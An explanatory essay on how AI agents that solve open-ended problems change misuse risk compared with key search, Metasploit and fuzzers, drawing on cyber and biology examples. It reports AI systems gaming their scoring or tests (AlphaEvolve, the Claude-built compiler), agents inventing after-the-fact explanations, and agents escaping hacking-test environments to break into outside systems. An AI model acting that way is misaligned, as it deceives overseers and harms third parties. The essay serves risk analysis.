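# Why AI systems that solve open-ended problems change misuse risk compared with brute-force attack tools

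## Attack tools before AI agents, and the terms of the debate

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who deliberately use a system to do damage. With cars, it includes the driver who runs someone down on purpose but not the driver whose brakes fail. "Expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its likelihood, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can count equally. DFRLab's *AI in Cyber and Software Security*, a 2024 brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction between hackers who use a model to break into computers and well-meaning users who suffer from a model's mistakes.

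Much of the worry about the misuse of artificial intelligence concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has grown since the arrival of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and act over many steps towards a goal. Computer attackers already had automated tools decades earlier. Some guessed secrets, some replayed a prepared attack, and some fed junk input to software until it crashed. Anyone who argues that AI agents change the risk is comparing them with those earlier tools, so it matters what the tools could and could not do.

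### Brute force

Brute force means trying the options in a defined set one after another until one works. To find a secret this way, the attacker needs the set and a way to recognise the right answer. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares the method to opening a safe by dialling one combination after another, which is all a burglar can do if the lock gives no clues by sound or touch.

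A brute-force attack usually targets an encryption key, a string of bits (ones and zeros) that unscrambles a message. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses a 56-bit key, which has 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16, possible values. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the work by 2^72, or about 4.7 × 10^21.

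Blaze and colleagues applied such numbers to attackers with different budgets, using late-1995 prices. Some attackers would buy off-the-shelf reprogrammable chips, while richer ones would commission chips that could only test keys. The table gives the estimated average time to find one key, which is the time needed to try half the possible keys.

| Attacker's budget and hardware | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
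|---|---|---|
| $10,000, off-the-shelf chips | 12 minutes | a year and a half |
| $300,000, off-the-shelf chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000, custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million, custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

The two key lengths differ by sixteen bits. Each extra bit doubles the search time, so sixteen multiply it by 65,536, which turns twelve minutes into about a year and a half, as in the first row. Buying more hardware changes the search time much less. Doubling the hardware halves the time but doesn't change the cost of each key, and the defender can cancel that gain by adding one bit. Encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, so the extra bit adds almost no work for the defender.

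In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, entered a key-search machine it had built for less than $250,000 in a public contest to read a message encrypted with DES. The machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. Trying every possible key at that speed would take about nine and a half days, so EFF was somewhat lucky; the key turned up after about a quarter of the possibilities, as Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* also records. A billion such machines working together would need around 60 billion years on average to find a 128-bit key.

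According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, predictions from the 1970s onwards about the falling cost of such a machine "turned out to be dead-on". The 1996 table was less accurate. Its figure was three hours for $300,000 of custom chips, but EFF's somewhat cheaper machine took between four and five days on average, roughly thirty times slower even after allowing for the budget. An error of this size matters less in key search than in most kinds of engineering, because a factor of thirty is worth only about five bits. A designer who fears that attacks will be thirty times faster than forecast can add five bits to the key.

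This is how a defender chooses a safety margin. Blaze and colleagues judged that a key of at least 75 bits would protect against the best-funded attackers at the time. They then assumed that the computing power available for a given sum would double every 18 months. Over 20 years, it would double a little over 13 times, and each doubling would remove one bit of protection, so they added about 14 bits and recommended a minimum of 90. They did the whole calculation before any attack, using only the size of the key space and a guess at the attacker's budget.

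It holds only if the attacker has no shortcut. Blaze and colleagues assumed this to do the arithmetic, but warned that cryptographers consider the assumption rash because ciphers often fall to cleverer attacks than key search. Key length therefore determines only a system's maximum strength. An attacker who finds a mistake in the cipher, or in the software around it, can get in with far less work than a key search, and the table gives no way to predict when that will happen.

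Where the defender can also limit the number of guesses, the calculation is even simpler. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls for PINs that unlock a device to have at least four characters. It allows no more than ten failed tries in a row, after which the device must disable that way of logging in. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so ten guesses give a thief a 0.1% chance of finding one picked at random. Six digits, the length NIST prefers, reduce the chance to 0.001%. A faster computer does not help, because the device limits the number of tries. But many people pick 1234, and a thief who starts with popular choices has a better chance than 0.1%, so NIST also recommends that the device refuse PINs on a list of common ones.

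### Scripted tools

The next kind of tool depends on flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

A scripted tool is a program that carries out attack steps its author wrote in advance. The best-known example is Metasploit, which H. D. Moore began in 2003 while working as a penetration tester, paid by organisations to break into their own systems. The user names a target and picks an exploit from a catalogue. Rapid7, which has owned Metasploit since 2009, describes each exploit in its *Glossary* as a sequence of commands aimed at one specific vulnerability. The user gains access to the machine if it has that vulnerability, but must try another exploit if the owner has already fixed it.

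Metasploit's catalogue of exploits started small. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, counted 11 exploits in the first release of October 2003 and 19 in the second, six months later. An early report by the trade magazine eWeek, *Open-Source Exploit Tool*, put the number at 35. The catalogue has kept growing, and Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026) lists 422 new modules over two years, including scanners and other helpers as well as exploits. Somebody still has to find each flaw and write the exploit for it before a user can run it.

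Moore's account also shows that scripts fail easily when a target differs from what they were written for. Most of the public exploits he reviewed at the time were useless for professional work because their authors had hard-coded details that varied between targets and left no notes on how to adjust them. Much of the early work on Metasploit was rewriting other people's exploits to run reliably. Once experts had done this, anyone who downloaded the program could use the results.

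In this way Metasploit lowered the skill floor, the least expertise a person needs to carry out an attack. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that the tool widened access to exploits, but only to a curated set, and that the operator still chose the target. They describe the actions of traditional tools as "enumerable", meaning that one could in principle list everything the tool can do. Defenders can also read that list and fix the vulnerabilities it covers.

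### Fuzzers

A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of varied inputs to software to see whether it crashes. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) traces the idea to a night in 1988, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was connected to his office computer by telephone during a thunderstorm. Static on the line scrambled what he typed, and the scrambled input crashed programs. He then had his students produce such input deliberately. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), by Miller, Fredriksen and So, reported that random input could crash 25–33% of the standard utility programs on every version of the Unix operating system tested.

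Thirty years later, Miller and others repeated the experiment. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Wilson, 2021) reports that 9 of 74 programs crashed or hung on Linux (12%), 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%) and 12 of 76 on MacOS (15%). Wilson calls this little improvement, which seems harsh given that the failure rate had fallen by roughly half, although the same programming errors were still causing the failures.

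Unlike the first fuzzer, modern fuzzers record what the program does with each input and use that to generate better inputs. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes their remaining limitation as "adaptivity without semantic grounding", meaning that the search improves with feedback but the fuzzer has no model of what the software is for. Miller's original test registers only crashes and hangs, so a program may respond to the input in a way that makes no sense and still pass, as the project's page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison notes. If a banking program let a customer withdraw the same £100 twice without crashing, a test of this kind would find nothing wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists flaws in complex business logic among those that automated techniques have trouble finding.

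A fuzzer produces an input that makes a program fail. Happe and colleagues call such findings "inert". A person still has to work out why the program failed and whether an attacker could use the fault, and then write the exploit. CSET adds that setting up a fuzzer and reading its results takes considerable expertise. Happe and colleagues go further and treat fuzzers as tools for users with a defender's infrastructure. That description fits today's large fuzzing installations better than the method's origins in student coursework.

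Fuzzing resembles brute force in the number of attempts it makes, but the time an attack would take cannot be calculated as it can for keys. A key search covers a finite list containing one right answer, whereas the possible inputs to a large program have no useful upper limit and nobody knows how many flaws they could expose. After a month without a crash, the defender still cannot say how much more searching an attacker would need. Running the same fuzzer first and fixing the flaws it finds is worth doing, but it gives the defender no figure comparable to the 60 billion years.

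### Earlier alarms

Attack tools caused alarm long before AI agents, often because people feared they would let unskilled attackers break into computers. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which looked for well-known security problems on networked computers. Their *What SATAN Is* (1995) explains that the tool reported these problems without exploiting them. *Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995) collected some of the reactions. The head of the US Defense Department's computer-security team said that releasing SATAN was "like handing a gun to a 12-year-old", and a security consultant compared it to rocket launchers. A trade newspaper quoted in The Independent compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes".

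Time's *The Devil in the Network* reported fears that the program was so easy to use that it would turn second-rate hackers into efficient ones. People downloaded tens of thousands of copies within two days, but by the end of the week the expected wave of attacks had not come. This was weak evidence that the critics were wrong, because a week is a short time and successful intruders have no reason to reveal themselves. Farmer himself expected the program to do some people serious damage. Bill Cheswick of Bell Laboratories gave Time a better argument against the critics, which was that attackers already had such tools and defenders had trouble getting them.

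Metasploit met a similar reception nine years later. Moore recalled that people dismissed the second release as a tool for "script kiddies", people who run attacks they do not understand, and a researcher quoted in eWeek worried about those users. The security expert Marcus Ranum told TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* that publishing such a tool was like arming stone throwers in a town of glass houses. He had since come to a more complicated view, that easier attacks push owners to harden systems they would otherwise have neglected. Disputes over publishing and exporting attack tools went on for years and centered on a question of measurement that has carried over into the AI debate.

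### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they already had. Suppose 60 out of 100 home cooks can make a decent soufflé with cookbooks and online videos, and 75 can when they can also ask an AI questions. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Reporting only the 75 would leave out how much the AI added.

The 60 in that example is the baseline, which is what the same people could do without the AI, usually with only internet access. The baseline varies from person to person, so the same tool helps some people more than others. Satellite navigation, for example, helps a tourist much more than a taxi driver who has worked in the city for twenty years. Cheswick's defence of SATAN was a claim about the attackers' baseline, and DFRLab raised the same issue about AI when it remarked that Google helps hackers too.

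The baseline for cyberattacks is high because it includes Metasploit, fuzzers and every other tool that anyone can download, and a good deal of crime does not need even those. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026*, 43.9% of the incidents the company investigated in 2025 began with a valid account that had no second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, and 24.6% began with the exploitation of a vulnerability. These are one firm's cases, and the figures do not separate attackers who had help from AI from those who did not. An intruder who already has a working password does not need a machine that finds zero-days to get in, and a measurement of uplift has to account for both this intruder and one who still needs a way in.

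## What counts as open-ended problem solving

Open-ended problem solving means reaching a stated goal when nobody has supplied the steps and nobody could list the possible solutions in advance. Arranging a wedding for 80 guests on £5,000 is open-ended, while opening a suitcase with a three-digit lock is not, because one of 1,000 known combinations will work. Key-search machines and Metasploit don't solve open-ended problems either. A key-search machine works through a list that its builders can describe completely beforehand, and Metasploit carries out steps that somebody has already written.

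Herbert Simon drew a similar distinction in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). One of his examples was designing a house. An architect might consider arches, an A-frame or a geodesic dome, in wood, marble or even ice, and anyone who tried to list all the options would keep thinking of more. Simon added that the problem is ill structured only if the architect does not use a standard design.

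Simon's house also lacks a definite test of success, because the client and architect work out what they want as they go along. Many computing problems do have such a test. A programmer may not know how to make a program run twice as fast, but can time a new version to see whether it does. AI systems have done especially well on problems like this, where the method is open but the test is definite. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a human defines the "What?" and the system works out the "How?".

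### Proposing, testing and revising

Suppose a shop's invoicing program has to add 20% tax to three items at 99p each. The total should be £3.56, but the program prints £3.57, so one of its tests fails. An AI agent told only to make the tests pass reads the code and guesses that the program rounds tax up where it should round down. It makes that change and reruns the test, but the total is now £3.54. The shift from a penny too high to two pence too low suggests that the program rounds the tax on each item separately, so the small errors add up. The agent makes it round once, on the whole bill, and the test passes. It then runs the other tests in case the repair has broken something else.

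Nobody told the agent that rounding was the problem, and it based its second proposal on how the first had failed. When a key-search machine tries a wrong key, by contrast, the failure rules out only that key.

AlphaEvolve runs the same cycle on a larger scale. The user supplies a rough first program and a scoring function. The system gives a language model some of its better programs so far, with their scores. The model proposes changes, the scoring function rates the new version, and that version joins the pool for later rounds. Novikov and colleagues tested the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

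*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 by Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Carlini had 16 agents, all copies of the company's Claude model, write a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. Carlini specified some of the design but not how to achieve it. The agents chose their own tasks, usually whatever seemed the next most obvious problem, and when stuck on a bug they often kept notes of what had already failed. After two weeks and just under $20,000 in fees, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux, though it produced slower code than established compilers do.

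### Autonomy, retrieval and speed

Autonomy, meaning the ability to act without supervision, is separate from the ability to solve open-ended problems. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, whatever the agent's ability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do simple arithmetic unsupervised. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) conflates the two properties when it uses degrees of autonomy to distinguish agents that execute predefined workflows from agents that act independently, and suggests that the former may need little oversight. Yet a computer worm that copies itself from machine to machine follows a predefined workflow with no supervision. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations presented as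 measures of autonomy rely on tests of capability.

Supervision is also less effective against misuse than against accidents, because the supervisor may be the attacker. Happe and colleagues point out that a person who means harm can approve each step.

Retrieval, or repeating a known answer, is harder to tell apart from problem solving. The clearest evidence against retrieval is an answer that nobody had before. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years, so it cannot have copied the method. The compiler is a less certain case. Claude had no internet access while writing it, but may have learned how from textbooks in its training data. The software company Modular reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation".

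Even mathematicians who work with these systems cannot always tell whether a system worked out a solution or reproduced one from its training data. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. For one of them, its answer closely resembled a construction in an earlier paper that they had not explicitly given to the system. AlphaEvolve may have rediscovered the idea, or the idea may have been in the language model's training data.

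Speed is the easiest of the three to separate from open-ended problem solving. EFF's key-search machine was extremely fast but couldn't solve anything else. A language model is very slow by comparison. Georgiev and colleagues note that one call to a model usually takes vastly more computation than making and checking a small random change, but that the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. They found that brute force is still hard to beat when checking takes very little computation. So they had AlphaEvolve write fast search programs, each of which could try millions of candidates within a fixed time limit of, say, 100 seconds, without calling the model for each one.

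### Hard cases

AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes how one widely used family of fuzzers learns from its results. When an altered input makes the program behave internally in a new way, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further. *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), a blog post by the original fuzzer's developer, shows what this rule can achieve. The developer started with a file containing only the word "hello" and used the fuzzer to feed variations of it to a program that reads JPEG images. After about six hours and several hundred million attempts, the fuzzer had produced a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall, without being given any information about images.

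This was possible because the fuzzer could detect when a guess was partly right. A byte, the unit in which computers store a character, has 256 possible values, so guessing two bytes together can take 65,536 attempts. If the program reacts as soon as the first byte is right, the fuzzer can find them one at a time in at most 512 attempts. Similarly, the safe in the brute-force comparison becomes much easier to open if each correct number makes a click.

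The post also describes a case where the method fails. If a program compares a 14-character phrase with the right one in a single step, a nearly correct guess gets the same result as any other wrong guess, and there are 2^112 possibilities, or about 5 × 10^33. A programmer could read the code, see the phrase and type it in, but the fuzzer can't, which is why its developer still calls it "a brute-force tool".

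This fuzzer meets part of the definition. It has a goal of sorts, it builds on its results, and nobody lists the inputs beforehand. However, its developer fixed the kinds of change it can make. It can alter, cut and splice data indefinitely, but it cannot look up the file format. By the test in Simon's discussion of proofs in logic, a problem is ill structured if the solver may bring in new resources that "occur" to it during the work. An AI agent can bring in such resources, including a fuzzer. According to CSET, agents can already set up fuzzers, run them, interpret the results and adjust the next run.

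A problem can be difficult and call for original solutions without being open-ended. A chess engine, for example, has a complete list of legal moves and a definite way to win. Choosing a single move is therefore close to a well-structured problem, but Simon thought that a whole game was not. The engine cannot examine every continuation, so it estimates how good each position is. The opponent may then do something unexpected, and neither player can take a move back. Even so, the rules limit the engine to legal chess moves, including when it plays one that no grandmaster would have considered.

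In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds hard to predict, even though studying its past output improves the observer's predictions. By this definition, AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, was open-ended within that one game, but the general-purpose models of 2024 were not. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) applies the term to agents that choose their own goals. Misuse requires neither property, because an attacker supplies the goal and may need the system to succeed only once.

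A model that only recombines known techniques can still be solving an open-ended problem, because there may be too many combinations to test. Fifty standard programming techniques, used in sequences of six, give 50^6, or about 15.6 billion, sequences. Testing them all at a minute each would take about 30,000 years, and the list would still omit every way of adapting a technique to the program in question. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at problems that needed "the right combination of standard ideas", and probably the wrong tool where progress called for deep new insight.

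Language models could be very useful to cyberattackers even if, as critics object, they only recombine what they have read. CSET observes that most software flaws discovered each year are variants of known patterns, and that discovering a new class of flaw is uncommon. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, argues that agents can raise risk without inventing a new class of attack, because they make the existing stages of an attack cheaper and faster.

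These cases fall along a scale, and Simon denied that there was any real boundary between them. A system's place on the scale depends on how much of the problem people have structured for it, by writing the test, limiting the moves or giving hints. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest possible set of points of a certain kind, and its sets were larger than the best known. When they told it only that a smaller set was possible, it immediately did better and eventually matched the known size. They found that it always performed much better for users who were experts in the problem. The same system may therefore solve a problem for an expert but not for a novice, so experts' results are weak evidence of what it would do for novices.

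### Why the cycle needs a cheap, reliable test

If a problem takes 1,000 attempts to solve, testing them one after another takes less than three hours at ten seconds per test, but more than eight years at three days per test. Software tests can often finish within seconds, while a biological experiment may take days and also needs materials and someone to carry it out. Running many experiments at once takes less time but doesn't reduce the materials needed.

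In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei argues that how easily AI can be trained to do a task depends on how easily its answers can be checked. The best checks give an undisputed verdict within seconds, can run in large numbers at once, contain little noise and show which of two answers is better. He contrasts tasks that have such checks with proposing a new diet, which anyone can do in a sentence but which would take years to evaluate. He thinks progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there.

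Novikov and colleagues accept the same limit for AlphaEvolve, which cannot take on tasks that require manual experiments. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that systems of this type can only make discoveries in fields that have an automatic evaluator, such as algorithms, proofs and code.

Better guesses reduce the number of attempts needed, so each test can take longer. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals from its language model, and each could take at most 20 minutes of computing to test. AlphaEvolve used stronger models, needed only thousands of proposals, and could spend around 100 hours of computing on a single test. Somebody who needs ten attempts at three days each will finish in a month, so slow experiments delay a good guesser much less than a poor one.

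An unreliable test can waste the whole effort. If one proposal in 10,000 works and the test wrongly passes 1% of the failures, about 100 bad proposals will pass along with the good one. The cycle also tends to expose weaknesses in the test. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Carlini warned that the test must be "nearly perfect" or Claude will solve the wrong problem, and put most of the project's effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Even so, Modular found design choices in the resulting compiler that seemed meant to pass the tests, and doubted that it would work well on other code.

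It also helps if a failure shows where the fault lies. When Carlini's agents began to compile Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then had an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, and used the compiler Claude had written for the rest. If Linux failed to run, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and different agents could work on different bugs. Laboratory failures are often less informative, since a bad result may come from a wrong idea or a contaminated sample.

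The risk an attacker takes in running a test depends on where it takes place. Someone with a private copy of a program can crash it repeatedly without anyone noticing. On another organisation's network, an attempt is like a move in Simon's chess game. It has consequences, the attacker cannot take it back, and the defender may respond. The ten-try limit on a PIN works by restricting the number of tests, so it would also hinder a clever guesser, though less than a brute-force one.

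### Three differences from older security tools

Happe and colleagues say agents differ from traditional security tools in three ways: their behaviour is unpredictable, their impact is open-ended, and their user base has no clear bounds. They find a precedent for each difference alone but consider the combination new.

A scanner or Metasploit gives much the same result each time, unless the target is unstable. An agent may take a different route on every run, and it may invent the explanation it gives afterwards. A user can also replace the agent's language model with a stronger one, which may give it abilities its developer never tested. Fuzzers are an earlier example of tools with unpredictable findings, but those findings do nothing on their own.

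An agent's impact is open-ended because it is given a general goal and a broad set of tools. The author of an ordinary exploit can warn the maintainers of the one program it affects and wait for a fix before publishing, but an agent's author has nobody in particular to warn. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching a class of penetration testers. The effects may also reach people no user meant to target. In incidents that came to light in July 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the environments where the companies were testing the agents' hacking skills and broke into other organisations' systems. Happe and colleagues cite a precedent in Nessus, a program that scans networks for known vulnerabilities. Its scans can disrupt delicate equipment in a power plant, with possibly catastrophic results. But few people can get into a power plant, and professional testers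 agree on limits before they start.

Plain-language instructions and pay-as-you-go prices let people use AI agents to attempt work that once required long training. Happe and colleagues worry that these newcomers miss the ethical education professionals receive and may be unable to judge whether an agent's output does what they intended. They cite as a precedent Metasploit, which offers curated exploits and leaves the choice of target to a human.

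A system can solve open-ended problems without varying from run to run. An agent that gave the same answer to the same request every time would still be open-ended if nobody could have listed its plans beforehand, whereas a fuzzer makes random changes and is not open-ended. The lack of such a list is a bigger problem for defenders than the variation, because they can check Metasploit's catalogue but an agent has none. The number of people who use a tool depends mostly on price, access and ease of use, not on whether it solves open-ended problems. Metasploit reached a large public without solving any problems itself, while an agent that ran only on one laboratory's computers might serve a handful of people.

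## The argument that misuse risk changes

Arguments that AI agents raise misuse risk draw on five premises, although few writers set out all of them:

1. AI agents find routes to a goal that no list contains.
2. They change their approach when a step fails.
3. They supply skill that the user lacks.
4. Copies run cheaply and in parallel.
5. Defences built against fixed tools therefore lose force.

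The conclusion is that people who want to do damage will do more of it, and that experience with older attack tools is a poor guide to how much more. All five premises apply to cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the argument depends mostly on the premise about skill.

| Premise | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New routes | Applies: most programs have flaws that nobody has catalogued | Matters less: known methods are already very hard to carry out | Agents succeed only where a scanner, a fuzzer or a ready-made exploit would have |
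| Adapting to failure | Applies: a test often takes seconds | Applies to advice on what went wrong, but each new try may take days | Agents get stuck at the first obstacle as often as scripts do |
| Supplying skill | Applies | Applies, and carries most of the argument | Novices with AI do no better than novices with only the internet |
| Cheap copies | Applies | Hardly applies: copying a model does not copy a laboratory | Copies all fail at the same point, or cost more than the attacks bring in |
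| Weaker defences | Applies to defences that depend on recognising known attacks | Less clear: many obstacles are physical, such as materials and equipment | Organisations that keep the same defences suffer no more break-ins as attackers take up agents |

### Grounds for the premises

According to Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a sophisticated exploit used to take deep expertise and a lot of manual work. Attackers therefore either concentrated on a few valuable targets or ran automated tools against thousands, and those tools worked only on known vulnerabilities. A small firm with its own booking system was fairly safe from both, because a generic exploit would not fit the system and a specialist would not bother with it. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to open a new route of attack by making such firms worth targeting.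 They did not assume that agents would routinely discover zero-days, but in April 2026, two months after their paper, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands, as Happe and colleagues record.

Some evidence that agents adapt comes from letting them work for longer. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute varied how many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) an agent could use on each task. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Part of the gain comes from having room to finish a long job, but a longer run also lets an agent explore and fix its mistakes, which a script cannot do. The institute found the largest gains where agents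 can check their own work, and suspects that gains are smaller where feedback is late or noisy. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Laboratory work also tends to give late and noisy feedback, so extra computing may help a biological attacker less.

An attacker can also use the extra computing power to make separate attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 83% with five attempts and 97% with ten. But copies of one model may all get stuck on the same problem, as Carlini's 16 agents did when they ran into the same bug. The simulation also had no active defenders and no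 penalty for setting off alarms. On a live network, the first failed attempt could alert the defenders, who could then block the other nine.

A criminal with thousands of possible victims can profit even if most attempts fail. Zhuo and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the largest total profit and does not care which victims provide it. With invented figures of $20 per attempt and $10,000 per success, one success in 500 covers the costs. Nobody could run a biological weapons project this way. Happe and colleagues point out that setting up a laboratory is expensive, whereas an off-the-shelf model costs very little to start using and running more copies adds little.

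The premise about defences is the least secure, because it holds for some defences and not others. Zhuo and colleagues point to signatures, the descriptions of known attacks that security software looks for. An agent can evade these by varying its methods or by using a system's normal functions as any logged-in user would. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and the security writer Bruce Schneier question two other assumptions that defenders have long made, that they have time to fix a vulnerability after it becomes known and that attackers cannot exploit one whose details remain secret. But a device that locks after ten wrong PINs does not depend on either assumption, or on recognising the attacker's method.

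### A simple model

A simple model treats expected harm as the product of four factors:

expected harm = people able and willing × attempts each × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people are able and willing to attack, each makes one attempt, and 1% of attempts succeed. On average, 10 attacks succeed. Now suppose that AI agents triple the number of people and that each person makes four attempts. The average rises to 120, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A defence that cuts the chance of success tenfold reduces the number to 12. If that defence relies on recognising familiar attacks, and only halves the chance of success because the new attacks are unfamiliar, 60 still succeed.

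Lowering the skill needed for an attack increases the number of people who can carry one out, and perhaps their chance of success. Cheap copies increase the number of attempts. New routes and adaptation increase the chance that an attempt works, which the example left at 1%. Doubling that chance would give 240 successes before accounting for any defence.

Because the factors multiply, harm is zero if any of them is zero. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, note the same property in the traditional formula for cyber risk, threat × vulnerability × impact. They add their scores instead, so that an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a score above zero. Adding makes sense for deciding whom to watch, though they accept that the total does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Multiplying is right for expected harm, because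 a weapon that nobody is willing to use does no damage.

The factors also affect one another, which the example ignores. The 2,000 newcomers are probably less competent than the original 1,000. If their chance of success is 0.2%, they add only 16 successes to the experienced group's 40, for a total of 56 instead of 120. The average loss may also fall. If agents mainly make it worthwhile to attack small firms, and each success costs the victim a tenth as much as before, 120 successes do about as much harm as 12 used to.

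Criminals who are able to use agents may not be willing to. Zhuo and colleagues consider the view that criminals will avoid agents because they are unreliable, costly and hard to conceal. They reply that phishing kits, ready-made sets of fake messages and websites, were also unreliable at first and still made money. This reply is convincing for large-scale fraud, but less so for an attacker who gets one chance at a well-guarded target.

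Biology differs in the model because the chance of success is very small and the possible loss is enormous. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, judges that even the worst cyberattacks would not come close to causing human extinction, whereas an engineered pandemic could be far deadlier than any natural one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt a biological attack, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI tripled the chance of success, the expected toll would rise to 3,000, yet about 997 years in every 1,000 would still pass without a successful attack. A few years without one would therefore be almost no evidence that AI has left the risk unchanged, so biological risk has to be assessed by testing what people can do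 with AI rather than by counting past attacks.

### Skill as a limit on who attacks

In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (The Guardian, June 2026), Schneier argues that the need for skill used to limit who could carry out cyberattacks and that AI is removing that limit. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but whatever they could do took skill. Script kiddies could attack without that skill by using ready-made tools, and as those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. AI widens the gap between skill and ability much faster than those tools did, since most of today's systems, not just the best, can carry out attacks with little direction.

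Schneier is also concerned about who the newcomers are. Any doctor knows enough to poison someone, and any bridge engineer knows how to bring down a bridge. Schneier thinks they rarely do so because their long professional training also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from a machine haven't had that training, and they don't belong to a professional community whose rules might restrain them.

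Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion about biology in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he starts from the kind of person who could release a plague today. That person is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose, and is therefore unlikely to want to. The people who do want to kill on a large scale mostly lack the ability, and AI could give it to them. Amodei worries that, besides reciting facts, a model might coach an average person through a process lasting weeks or months and help solve problems along the way, much as technical support does for a computer user.

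If training teaches people restraint, anyone who can skip the training won't learn it. If the years of study instead mainly screen out people who lack patience and discipline, many of those people will also give up on a project that takes months, even with a coach. Amodei accepts this second possibility and calls the gap between what models make possible and what bad actors do the best objection to the argument, but still thinks it is flimsy protection, because ideological terrorists can be very patient and a single case would be enough. Even some highly trained people have been exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years during his bombing campaign.

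Neither explanation fits hacking as well as it fits medicine or biology. Happe and colleagues observe that malicious hackers typically work outside professional ethics and follow codes of their own, so skill and restraint have never been closely linked in hacking. Lack of skill also did little to prevent some kinds of attack. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* quotes Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, who calls the crime groups Lapsus$ and Killnet "great examples of successful 'script kiddies'". The groups' methods included tricking people and flooding websites with traffic. AI therefore has less of a skill barrier to remove in cases like these than in biology.

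Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) provides some direct evidence about attackers' skill. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. This small gap supports the premise about skill. It also gives one example of a defence that has become less effective, because security teams have traditionally treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a dangerous attacker. In the longer version of the study, Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = 0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the attacker's risk score, with skill accounting for about 8% of the variation in the latter.

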